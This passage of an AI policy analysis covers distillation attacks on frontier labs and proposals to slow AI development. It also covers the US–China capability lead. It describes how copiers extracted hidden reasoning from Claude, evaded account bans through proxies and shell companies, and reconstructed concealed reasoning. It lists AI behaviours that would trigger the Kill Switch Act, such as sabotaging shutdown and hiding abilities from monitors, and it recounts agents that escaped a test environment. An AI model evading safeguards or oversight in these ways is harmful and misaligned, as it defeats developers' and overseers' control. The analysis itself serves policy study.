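A low average success rate may not be enough if attackers can search for the techniques that work. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the few that worked in a larger campaign. At OpenAI's new rate of 0.2%, a search of that size would still produce about 24 successes. The defender therefore has to detect the search and stop it. Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests to make such searches more expensive, and it sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins, as Clubic reported in *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

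Banning accounts does little on its own if a proxy can open new ones. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Rivals can also avoid contact with the lab by buying saved conversations. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges with Claude. Many of those customers want Claude for their own work, so their requests would not look like distillation.

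Rivals may be able to partly replace even well-hidden reasoning. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically. Because code also remains visible, hiding reasoning is unlikely to end distillation, though it should make it slower and more expensive. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

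Better protection at one lab can also send copiers to another. Anthropic says Zhipu stopped trying to distill cyber skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model a US government testing centre had assessed, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. There is a case for common rules if no lab can benefit fully from protection unless every lab is well protected.

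### Theft, broken contract or ordinary practice

Politicians often call distillation stealing, but in February Anthropic made the narrower complaint that the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) noted that it is hard to say where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic is also in an awkward position to complain, since it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books.

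Whether copying a model through ordinary access is theft depends on what the copier did. A company that opens an account honestly, pays for it and trains on the answers may have broken a contract, but it has taken only what the lab sold it. The lab may not own the answers, because American copyright law requires human authorship. A company that uses false identities and stolen credit cards has committed fraud, whatever it does with the answers. The word "theft" fits best when someone extracts reasoning that the lab encrypted and never meant to sell, because trade secret law protects information that its owner has tried to keep secret. A company that buys saved transcripts is harder to classify, since it may never have agreed to the lab's terms.

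A legislature should penalize fraud, resale by prohibited proxies and the extraction of protected reasoning. A general ban on learning from another model's outputs would also catch students, academics and small companies, and American labs might find it hard to obey themselves.

### What a state could add

The least expensive way for governments to help is to pass on warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI already share technical signs of distillation with other developers, and OpenAI also reported the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels. An agency could add intelligence about who controls a proxy or shell company, information a lab can't easily discover itself. Congress could assure competitors that exchanging such warnings won't expose them to antitrust lawsuits.

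A law could go further and require AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to verify the identity of customers with large accounts, much as banks have to verify their customers. Some copiers would still get through with stolen credentials. But if the rule covered every provider, copiers couldn't move to the one with the weakest checks, and a high threshold for what counts as a large account would spare most ordinary users.

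Trade blacklists could threaten companies that an American court can't reach. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Anthropic was asking for government help against Alibaba in June, but that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Banning Alibaba from using Claude would change little, because Anthropic already refuses to serve it. A blacklist would hurt more by cutting off American chips, cloud services and business partners. It could also provoke retaliation, so officials should have someone other than the accuser examine the logs before they list a company.

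Fines and prosecutions would work better against proxies than against Chinese labs, because some proxies rely on American servers and payment systems. The September alert from the FBI and the other agencies named companies without punishing them. Such alerts mainly help defenders, though they may also deter businesses from working with the named companies.

The AI Cyber Defense Act is milder than any of these penalties. Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides introduced it in the House on 22 October. MeriTalk reports that it would have NIST, the federal standards institute, work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have to begin consulting companies within 180 days and publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for developing them. Any later penalty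 would need a shared definition of these attacks. But voluntary standards would not oblige a poorly protected lab to improve, and MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its campaign. The bill went to the House science committee and will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

### The cost to honest users

Anthropic says its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, but software that uses Claude can send hundreds of requests a day. If errors were random and occurred at the full 0.1% rate, a developer who sent 500 requests in a day would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block, and might have to pay for it. Anthropic also warns developers that some programs will need changes, especially those that shorten or rewrite earlier parts of a conversation. Large customers can handle these problems more easily than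 a student or a small firm.

The loss to researchers is harder to replace. They can't study how a model reached an answer if they see only a summary of its reasoning, and they may struggle to measure the model at all. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks in one independent test overall, but only 17.6% of those on which its safeguards diverted responses to the older Opus 4.8. Those safeguards also serve purposes other than preventing distillation, but they show why measurement is difficult. When they are on, the score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. Testing with them off would mean measuring a product the public can't use. Anthropic can also change the safeguards between tests, as it did in June when it revised its restrictions on requests about developing frontier models (Anthropic, 2026).

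Labs could reduce this drawback by letting vetted researchers, such as evaluators, study the full reasoning on site. A government that required identity checks could require this access in the same law and let an outside body choose the researchers, so that labs couldn't exclude their critics.

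## Choosing what to slow, and by how much

Even with perfect security and no one copying its models, a lab could still build new ones as fast as it was able. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 computer scientists called for tools to pace AI. Officials would need such tools before setting most speed limits, because they can't tell whether a lab has slowed down without measuring how fast it is moving.

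Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now for work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

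His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier lab, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. In September he raised the idea of a speed limit on recursive self-improvement only as part of those global talks, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. On 30 November he proposed it as domestic law, as one of five principles that Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, summarised:

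- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would publish serious incidents.
- Agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
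- Safety standards would rise with a model's abilities, and the government could stop the training or use of a model that fell short of them.

The table compares these ideas with the other main instruments. Real bills often combine several of them.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who decides | How long it lasts | What it slows | How a lab could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with power to block | A model is ready for release | A testing agency | Weeks, or until the lab fixes the problem | Release, and development only if the rule covers internal use | Keep using the model internally |
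| Limit on compute | A lab reaches a set amount of computing | A regulator | Until the regulator changes the number | Development | Find better training methods, or disguise research as customer service |
| Waiting period | A lab finishes a much more capable model | A legislature, then an agency that can add days | 60 to 90 days per model | Development | Split one advance into several small ones |
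| Emergency shutdown | A serious incident | The secretary of Homeland Security, in the House bill | No set limit | Use of a running model | Keep the model in-house |
| Ban on superintelligence | A model nears a set level of ability | A legislature, then whoever measures ability | Until repeal | Development near the limit | Understate the model's ability |

### Testing with a power to block

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it in the House on 10 November, MeriTalk reported. Before releasing a powerful model, or deploying one it had substantially modified, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency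 (NSA) access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

That deadline protects companies from an agency that delays its reviews, but it would also let untested models through whenever the NSA had too few people to test them in time. The workload could be heavy. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan. If each had needed a 60-day review, the NSA could have been reviewing all four at once, from just one company. A safer rule would let the agency suspend the deadline for a model that had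 already shown a dangerous ability, and keep the automatic release for the rest.

The Act would do little to slow development. A lab could use its new model for research throughout the 60 days, and could have the next generation well under way by the time it released the model. The NSA would also check only whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had asked in June for mandatory tests of two further dangers, loss of control and automated AI research, which matter most to anyone worried about the pace of development.

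His own version would reach training and internal use, so it could slow development. But somebody would have to decide which models fail. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risks is too immature to settle them. He would still give the government the power to block models, since he trusts companies even less to weigh their profits against the public's safety. thezvi points out that the major labs already test their models and bring in outside testers, so requiring tests adds little unless a bad result has consequences.

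### Limits on compute

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group would rather cap the compute a lab spends on AI research. An inspector can enforce a cap by counting chips and the hours they run, without having to judge whether a model is dangerous. The cap can also take effect before a dangerous model exists.

A cap on compute slows progress but doesn't stop it, because training methods keep improving. Suppose a lab quadruples its compute every year while its methods become three times as efficient. Its effective compute, meaning the compute it would need to get the same results with the old methods, grows twelvefold a year. If a regulator froze the lab's compute, its effective compute would only triple each year. That is 1.6 doublings a year instead of 3.6, or a bit less than half the former pace. The slowdown might be larger, since researchers need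 compute for experiments to find better methods. It might be smaller if AI researchers learned to get more from each experiment.

The hardest part is separating research from other uses of compute. Labs use the same chips to serve customers, and much reinforcement learning consists of a model answering questions, which looks like customer traffic from outside. Capping research alone would therefore require inspectors who could see what each group of chips was running. Capping all compute would avoid this need but would also limit how many people could use existing models.

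### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei's waiting period applies to what a lab does with its newest model, regardless of the amount of compute. It would give researchers time to study each model before it influenced its successor. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

Suppose a lab produces a new generation of models every four months, and must wait 90 days before using each generation to help develop the next. If all work stopped during the wait, the cycle would grow to seven months, and the lab would go from three generations a year to about 1.7.

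That is the upper limit, because work wouldn't stop during the wait. The staff could collect data, run experiments and use the previous model, whose own wait would be over. If the lab worked at half speed without its newest model, it would do a month and a half of work during the three-month wait. The cycle would then take five and a half months, or 2.2 generations a year. At 80% of full speed, the cycle would take 4.6 months, or 2.6 generations a year.

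A finding by METR helps to choose between these cases. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If so, a lab that gave up AI entirely would still work at about half speed, and one that gave up only its newest model would work faster. So today a 90-day wait would add at most about a month and a half to each generation. The rule would slow a lab more as models took over more of the research, because the lab would lose more by going without its best one. That is useful in a speed limit, but it also means that early results would understate both the benefits and the drawbacks.

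Lifland and his colleagues modelled the same proposal in more detail. They assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement, however small, which they call a generous assumption. Their median estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They stress that these estimates are very uncertain. The estimates also depend on their view of how fast AI will speed up its own development, and the team has already had to push back the dates in *AI 2027*.

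A lab could weaken the rule by improving its model in many small steps, each too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities". Regulators could respond by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, instead of the one just before it. If the law exempted safety research, a lab could also claim that its work qualified. Some of these claims would be honest, since a better method for making a model follow instructions also makes it more useful. Once a company released a new model, its competitors could use it for their own research, unless the law applied the model's wait to every lab that used it.

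Nobody outside a lab can see which model its researchers are using, so the waiting period would depend on the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wants them in place before any law passes, so that companies can verify one another's voluntary commitments. Anthropic began working with METR in October, and METR's finding about research speed suggests that evaluators can learn things regulators would need to know. But to enforce a wait, evaluators would need daily records of what each model was doing, and the labs have so far held back some of the access they promised.

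### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic has started a smaller version of the wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Once staff have judged the model safe for internal use, they may use it for safety and security research during that time. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period.

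The company also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by then. Smaller research and development projects continued. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It is also reviewing the data and practice tasks it uses in training, in case they cause bad behaviour. Separately, it delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

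These measures would affect the pace of AI development very differently, even though they sound similar. In Lifland's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. The effect is small because research on methods continued during those six weeks, so the lab can start its next run with better ones. A 14-day wait before every new model could postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of most white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout. The release pause does not slow research directly, although it costs the company revenue.

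The pretraining delay may still be worthwhile. More than 100 people working on safety can achieve something in six weeks, even if the delay hardly slows AI progress, and Anthropic gets to practise holding back before the stakes are higher. But a legislator should not count a delay in one training run as a slowdown unless research slows too.

### Emergency shutdown

The waiting period is meant for ordinary times. For emergencies, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Companies would have to maintain the ability to restrict or shut down their models, and the secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The government would not be able to shut models down directly, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill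 Switch Act* explains.

The bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of compute at market prices. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary could act after any of several kinds of incident:

- A system sabotages an instruction to shut it down.
- A system hides its abilities or actions from those monitoring it.
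- A system pursues a goal its developer never intended.
- Unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage.

The order would have to be proportionate, so it might only reduce the computing power a model gets or switch off one ability. A company that defied it could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a firm that only just met the revenue test, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the model.

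A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders. In a real emergency, the government needs to act before a court can. If orders expired quickly unless a judge extended them, the government could still act fast, but an administration would find it harder to use an old incident to keep a company under its control.

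The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that one of the models involved was unreleased, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. Congress could end the testing exemption once a system affects outside computers, and extend the bill to models in internal use.

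Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the whole approach in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion, and that companies would treat the legal minimum as good enough and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is strong. The Hugging Face attack had been over for a week when OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so an order from Washington would have come too late. The duty to keep a working off switch would have been more useful than the power to order its use, because OpenAI could have acted as soon as it knew.

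Nothing in the bill would clearly slow development either. An order could stop one model from running while the lab trained its successor.

### Limits on superintelligence

Amodei's essay appeared on the same day as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on ability itself. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. It therefore wants to limit how far AI may surpass people, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Below that limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI gives no figures or dates and doesn't say who would enforce the limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV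 Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI would measure ability partly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average −log *p* penalty over a long text, the same penalty that labs use in training. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10, while a better model that gave each 50% would have a perplexity of 2.

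Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it can miss important changes in a model. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a lab could stay within a threshold while its model became more dangerous. Scores from two labs are also comparable only if both use the same text, which neither model has seen before, and count words the same way. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity, and would probably have to rely mainly on those.

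For the first threshold, OpenAI wants to look at monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Labs rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out. Some newer designs, called looped transformers, pass information through the same layers several times before producing a word, which could hide more of the reasoning. OpenAI says it has evidence that looping did not reduce monitorability much. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants Congress to ask which experiments the company ran. Until outsiders can see those experiments, a threshold based on monitorability would depend mostly on trusting the lab.

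A complete ban on superintelligence would be simpler to explain, and Wiblin expects it to become the rallying cry if an AI system causes a shocking disaster. But nobody can be sure before training how capable a model will be, so a regulator would have to stop labs some way short of superintelligence to keep them from building it by accident. To decide where, the regulator would need a compute limit or a test, just as it would under the milder rules. Wiblin advises drafting careful legislation now, because a legislature acting in anger after a disaster may care more about punishing companies than about getting such details right.

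### What a pause in virus research let through

The United States has tried pausing a narrow kind of dangerous research before. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House halted new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily through the air among mammals or cause worse disease in them. The government asked scientists who already had funding, public or private, to stop voluntarily. The pause had no fixed end date and lasted until December 2017, when a new system for reviewing such experiments was ready.

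The pause initially stopped 21 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Over the next three years the agency let ten continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some scientists had argued that they needed altered MERS viruses to infect mice and test treatments. The pause never covered other pathogens, and it did not legally bind work without federal funding. It also exempted tests of natural viruses unless scientists expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous.

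Whether the pause applied therefore depended largely on what people expected an experiment to produce. In 2016, the NIH decided that the pause did not apply to a grant that supported work on hybrid bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, because it did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous to people. It told the grant holder to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. By then the experiment would already have produced the kind of virus the pause was meant to prevent.

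An AI rule that blocked training runs "expected" to produce a dangerous model would have the same weakness, since the lab would know the most about what a run might produce and would have a reason to predict little danger. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because it starts from a finished model that evaluators can test, and a compute limit avoids it too. Nearly half of the paused virus projects eventually went ahead under exceptions, and their supporters also had public health reasons. An exemption for AI safety research could similarly let through much of the work a pause was meant to stop, so an outside body should decide which research counts as safety work.

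The government could impose the virus pause quickly because it was paying for the research. Frontier labs mostly spend private money, so withholding grants would not stop them.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents and hurt open models

After Amodei's November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, revived the complaint that strict rules protect established companies, Freedom Bunker reported. Lawfare noted that Amodei usually answers that the rules should exempt smaller firms that aren't at the frontier.

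Whether Le Pogam is right depends on the policy. Mandatory testing has fixed costs, which weigh more on a newcomer than on OpenAI. A waiting period weighs more on the leaders if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, because a lab that is catching up doesn't have to wait. A compute cap also limits the biggest spenders first. Both would narrow the gap between the leaders and everyone else. That would give incumbents more reason to complain than newcomers, and it might also trouble people who worry about races, since more labs would be close together at the front.

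The objection about open-weight models is harder to answer. A company that has published its weights cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so it could not fully obey the kill switch bill. The bill requires the secretary to consider how companies make their weights available, but does not specify what should follow. If the secretary demanded control over every copy, large companies would have to stop publishing their best models. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, instead concluded from the attack on his own company that every defender should have broad access to AI, because safety work done in secret by a single company won't be enough.

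His argument is persuasive for models whose abilities are already widespread. It is weaker for a new frontier model, because nobody can recall published weights if a danger appears later. Congress could apply the shutdown duty only to copies a company runs itself, and require a full review before the company publishes the weights of a model above a high threshold. The automatic release in the American AI Security Act would suit this review poorly, because if the NSA misses its deadline, it can act later only if the model has stayed on the company's servers.

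### Whether the rules are far too weak

Other critics think the proposals would hardly change anything. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström would stop the car. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait he puts the offer at 85. Even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous abilities, which he considers an optimistic assumption, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days.

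A 90-day wait would add at most a year and a half over the same six generations, or about nine months if the lab worked at half speed without its newest model. Amodei wants an extra year or two. At half speed, each wait would have to last about four months to gain one year and about eight months to gain two. On Lifland's estimates, the proposal falls even further short. The initial 60 to 90 days would therefore probably not gain the time Amodei says is needed, and the total delay would depend largely on whether the agency used its discretion to lengthen the wait.

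Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the goal as well. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Wiblin wants only a slowdown while models are near human level, so that people can still check their work and correct their behaviour. Without one, he thinks companies will more likely than not build superintelligent systems that are misaligned and able to hide it.

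Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he believes companies can build AI safely if they make the right choices. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would notice if it stopped being true. The criticism is fair because the right length of a slowdown depends on how long the safety work will take, and Amodei has not published an estimate. But his critics can't show that the work will take many years either.

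thezvi also doubts that companies would follow the spirit of the rules. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily game a legal duty to write risk reports, and notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety document to comply with California law while keeping a separate one as its own policy. This is a reason to prefer rules that evaluators can check against records, such as a count of chips or the date on which a model first did research, over rules that a lab can satisfy with a well-written report.

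A legislature can act before settling how much time safety needs. It could begin with a 90-day wait and write into the law what would lengthen it, such as a finding by evaluators that AI had tripled the speed of a lab's research, or that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. It could also prepare a cap on research compute in case longer waits failed. Labs would know what to expect, and the agency would not have to win a new political fight each time the evidence became more worrying.

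## Estimating what a slowdown would do to the lead over China

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would carry on and overtake the United States. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and said that "every month counts". Amodei accepts part of this argument, and Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead. If Chinese labs would keep up their present pace regardless of what American labs did, a seven-month lead would allow at most seven months of caution. But if Chinese labs depend on American models to learn from, they would slow down too.

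### How far behind China is

The seven-month average comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Such figures usually measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current score, which is a forecast and much less certain.

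Some measures for 2026 are lower. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute's figure covers only cyber tasks, so it doesn't show that China has caught up as much in other fields.

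The gap also widens and narrows because labs release models months apart. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model every four months, and each is five months behind on the day it comes out. Just before the next release, the lab is nearly nine months behind. Headlines tend to appear on release day, when the gap is narrowest. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, though the article said newer American models could restore some of that lead.

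Release dates probably understate the American lead, because American labs keep models in-house for longer before release, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, which would bring the lead to about nine months.

### What the compute advantage is worth

The think tank IFP estimated how much Chinese labs depend on American ones, starting with compute. ChinaTalk reports its estimate that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the lead Epoch measures. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks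 the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

The lead in months can be estimated from the compute ratio by using the earlier example of a lab whose effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A rival that grew at the same rate from one-sixteenth of the compute would need log 16 ÷ log 12 years, or about 13.4 months, to reach the leader's present level. This is not IFP's own calculation, but it gives nearly the same answer.

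The lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. A ratio of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months to the lead. Distillation's effect, at 6.5 months, equals two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The result depends heavily on the compute ratio of 16. IFP itself used a ratio of about 10 in an August 2026 report, which put the current lead at about eight months. The report said that stopping distillation could add about seven more, but that figure came from the American industry, which wants government help against distillation. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of just over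 five. At 3.25 months per doubling, that advantage would account for 7.8 months, close to the whole lead in IFP's report. Copying would then explain almost none of China's progress, and an American slowdown would hardly slow Chinese labs.

The Federal Reserve's figures cover whole countries, though, and a race between labs depends more on how much compute the top labs can use. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. He had no obvious reason to overstate his competitors' advantage, but his range is too wide to confirm a figure of 16.

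The evidence on distillation is even thinner. IFP relied partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on answers from its own R1 model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), this reduced the pretraining compute needed severalfold on a test of difficult science questions, but by multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of tasks. Cutting it by half would be worth 3.25 months, and cutting it by seven-eighths would be worth 9.75 months. In its experiments, DeepSeek could also see all of R1's reasoning, while American labs now hide most of their models' reasoning.

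On the other hand, distillation may help Chinese labs more now than in early 2025. American firms spend more than half their compute on work related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and a lab that distills their models can skip much of that work. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese labs can also buy training data and practice tasks far more cheaply a few months after American labs have paid full price. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. A lab that already knows what worked can avoid part of the remaining spending by skipping some failed experiments.

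### Cutting American compute

The table applies IFP's figures to a one-off cut in American labs' compute. Each entry is calculated from those figures and shows how many months the lead would settle at after the cut had affected several generations of models.

| American compute | If Chinese labs copied nothing | If copying closes half the gap | If copying is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
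| Unchanged | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Halved | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| Quartered | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

Halving compute would therefore shorten the lead by at most about 3.25 months, and quartering it by about 6.5 months, which is the entire lead. These losses would be half as large if copying closes a share of the gap rather than a fixed number of months. Closing a share is more plausible for distillation, because a lab has little to learn from a model no better than its own. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on compute would erase a sizable part of the US lead but probably not all of it.

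A cap that never rose would be riskier than a single cut. If Chinese labs doubled their compute every year while American labs stood still, the American advantage would shrink by one doubling a year and disappear after four years. If Chinese labs quadrupled their compute every year, the advantage would disappear after two. A legislature that wanted a long-lasting cap would have to let it rise or find a way to limit China's compute too.

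### Delaying releases

A release delay has a different effect because American labs keep building. ChinaTalk gives an example in which distillation and similar techniques are worth about six months to China. If American labs held each model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' released models might then hardly change.

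ChinaTalk's example assumes that Chinese labs would lose the full six months. If copying closes only half the gap, they would lose three months. The gap between released models would then narrow from 6.5 months to 3.5, while the gap between the best models inside the labs would grow from 6.5 to 9.5. A government mainly worried about military or research uses would care more about the gap inside the labs, and a company worried about its customers would care more about the gap between released models.

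American companies would lose some sales during the delay, but Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily get all of them. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. If they doubled their revenue entirely at the expense of those two, the American companies would lose only about 10% of theirs. Price wouldn't draw every customer away either, since Kimi K3 costs an average of $0.94 per task, only slightly less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Anthropic might also lose about 5 to 7% of its revenue through its new defences against distillation. Under a limit on research compute, labs could recover some lost revenue by using the spare chips to serve more customers.

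### Why leaks matter to a slowdown

A slowdown and a leak both shorten the lead. Suppose Chinese labs would be 13 months behind on their own, copying closes half the gap, and new rules delay American progress by six months. Without copying, the rules would cut the lead from 13 months to 7. With copying, they would cut it from 6.5 months to 3.5, because Chinese labs would have less to copy and would themselves be delayed by three months.

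Under these assumptions, China would overtake only if the delay exceeded 13 months, with or without copying. That is twice the measured lead of 6.5 months, which persists despite heavy copying, so Amodei's rule that the lead limits the slowdown is too strict if he means the measured lead. Stopping the copying would not raise the 13-month limit, but it would double the lead for any shorter delay, which matters to a government that wants a safe margin.

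Amodei's proposed waiting period fits within the limit. On Lifland's estimates, it would cause a delay of about two to five months and leave a lead of 4 to 5.5 months. The extra year Amodei wants would leave a lead of about two weeks. The second year he mentions would put China 11 months ahead unless its labs slowed for some other reason.

This calculation would no longer hold if China stole a lab's model weights. Copying the newest model would erase the lab's lead at once, even if the lab had not released the model. IFP expects foreign states to prioritize such a theft if American companies train a model that can fully automate AI research. China could then overtake the US well before the 13 months were up. A lab can't build up a lead to use for safety work if its models are stolen, so a government that wants a long slowdown has to secure the labs first.

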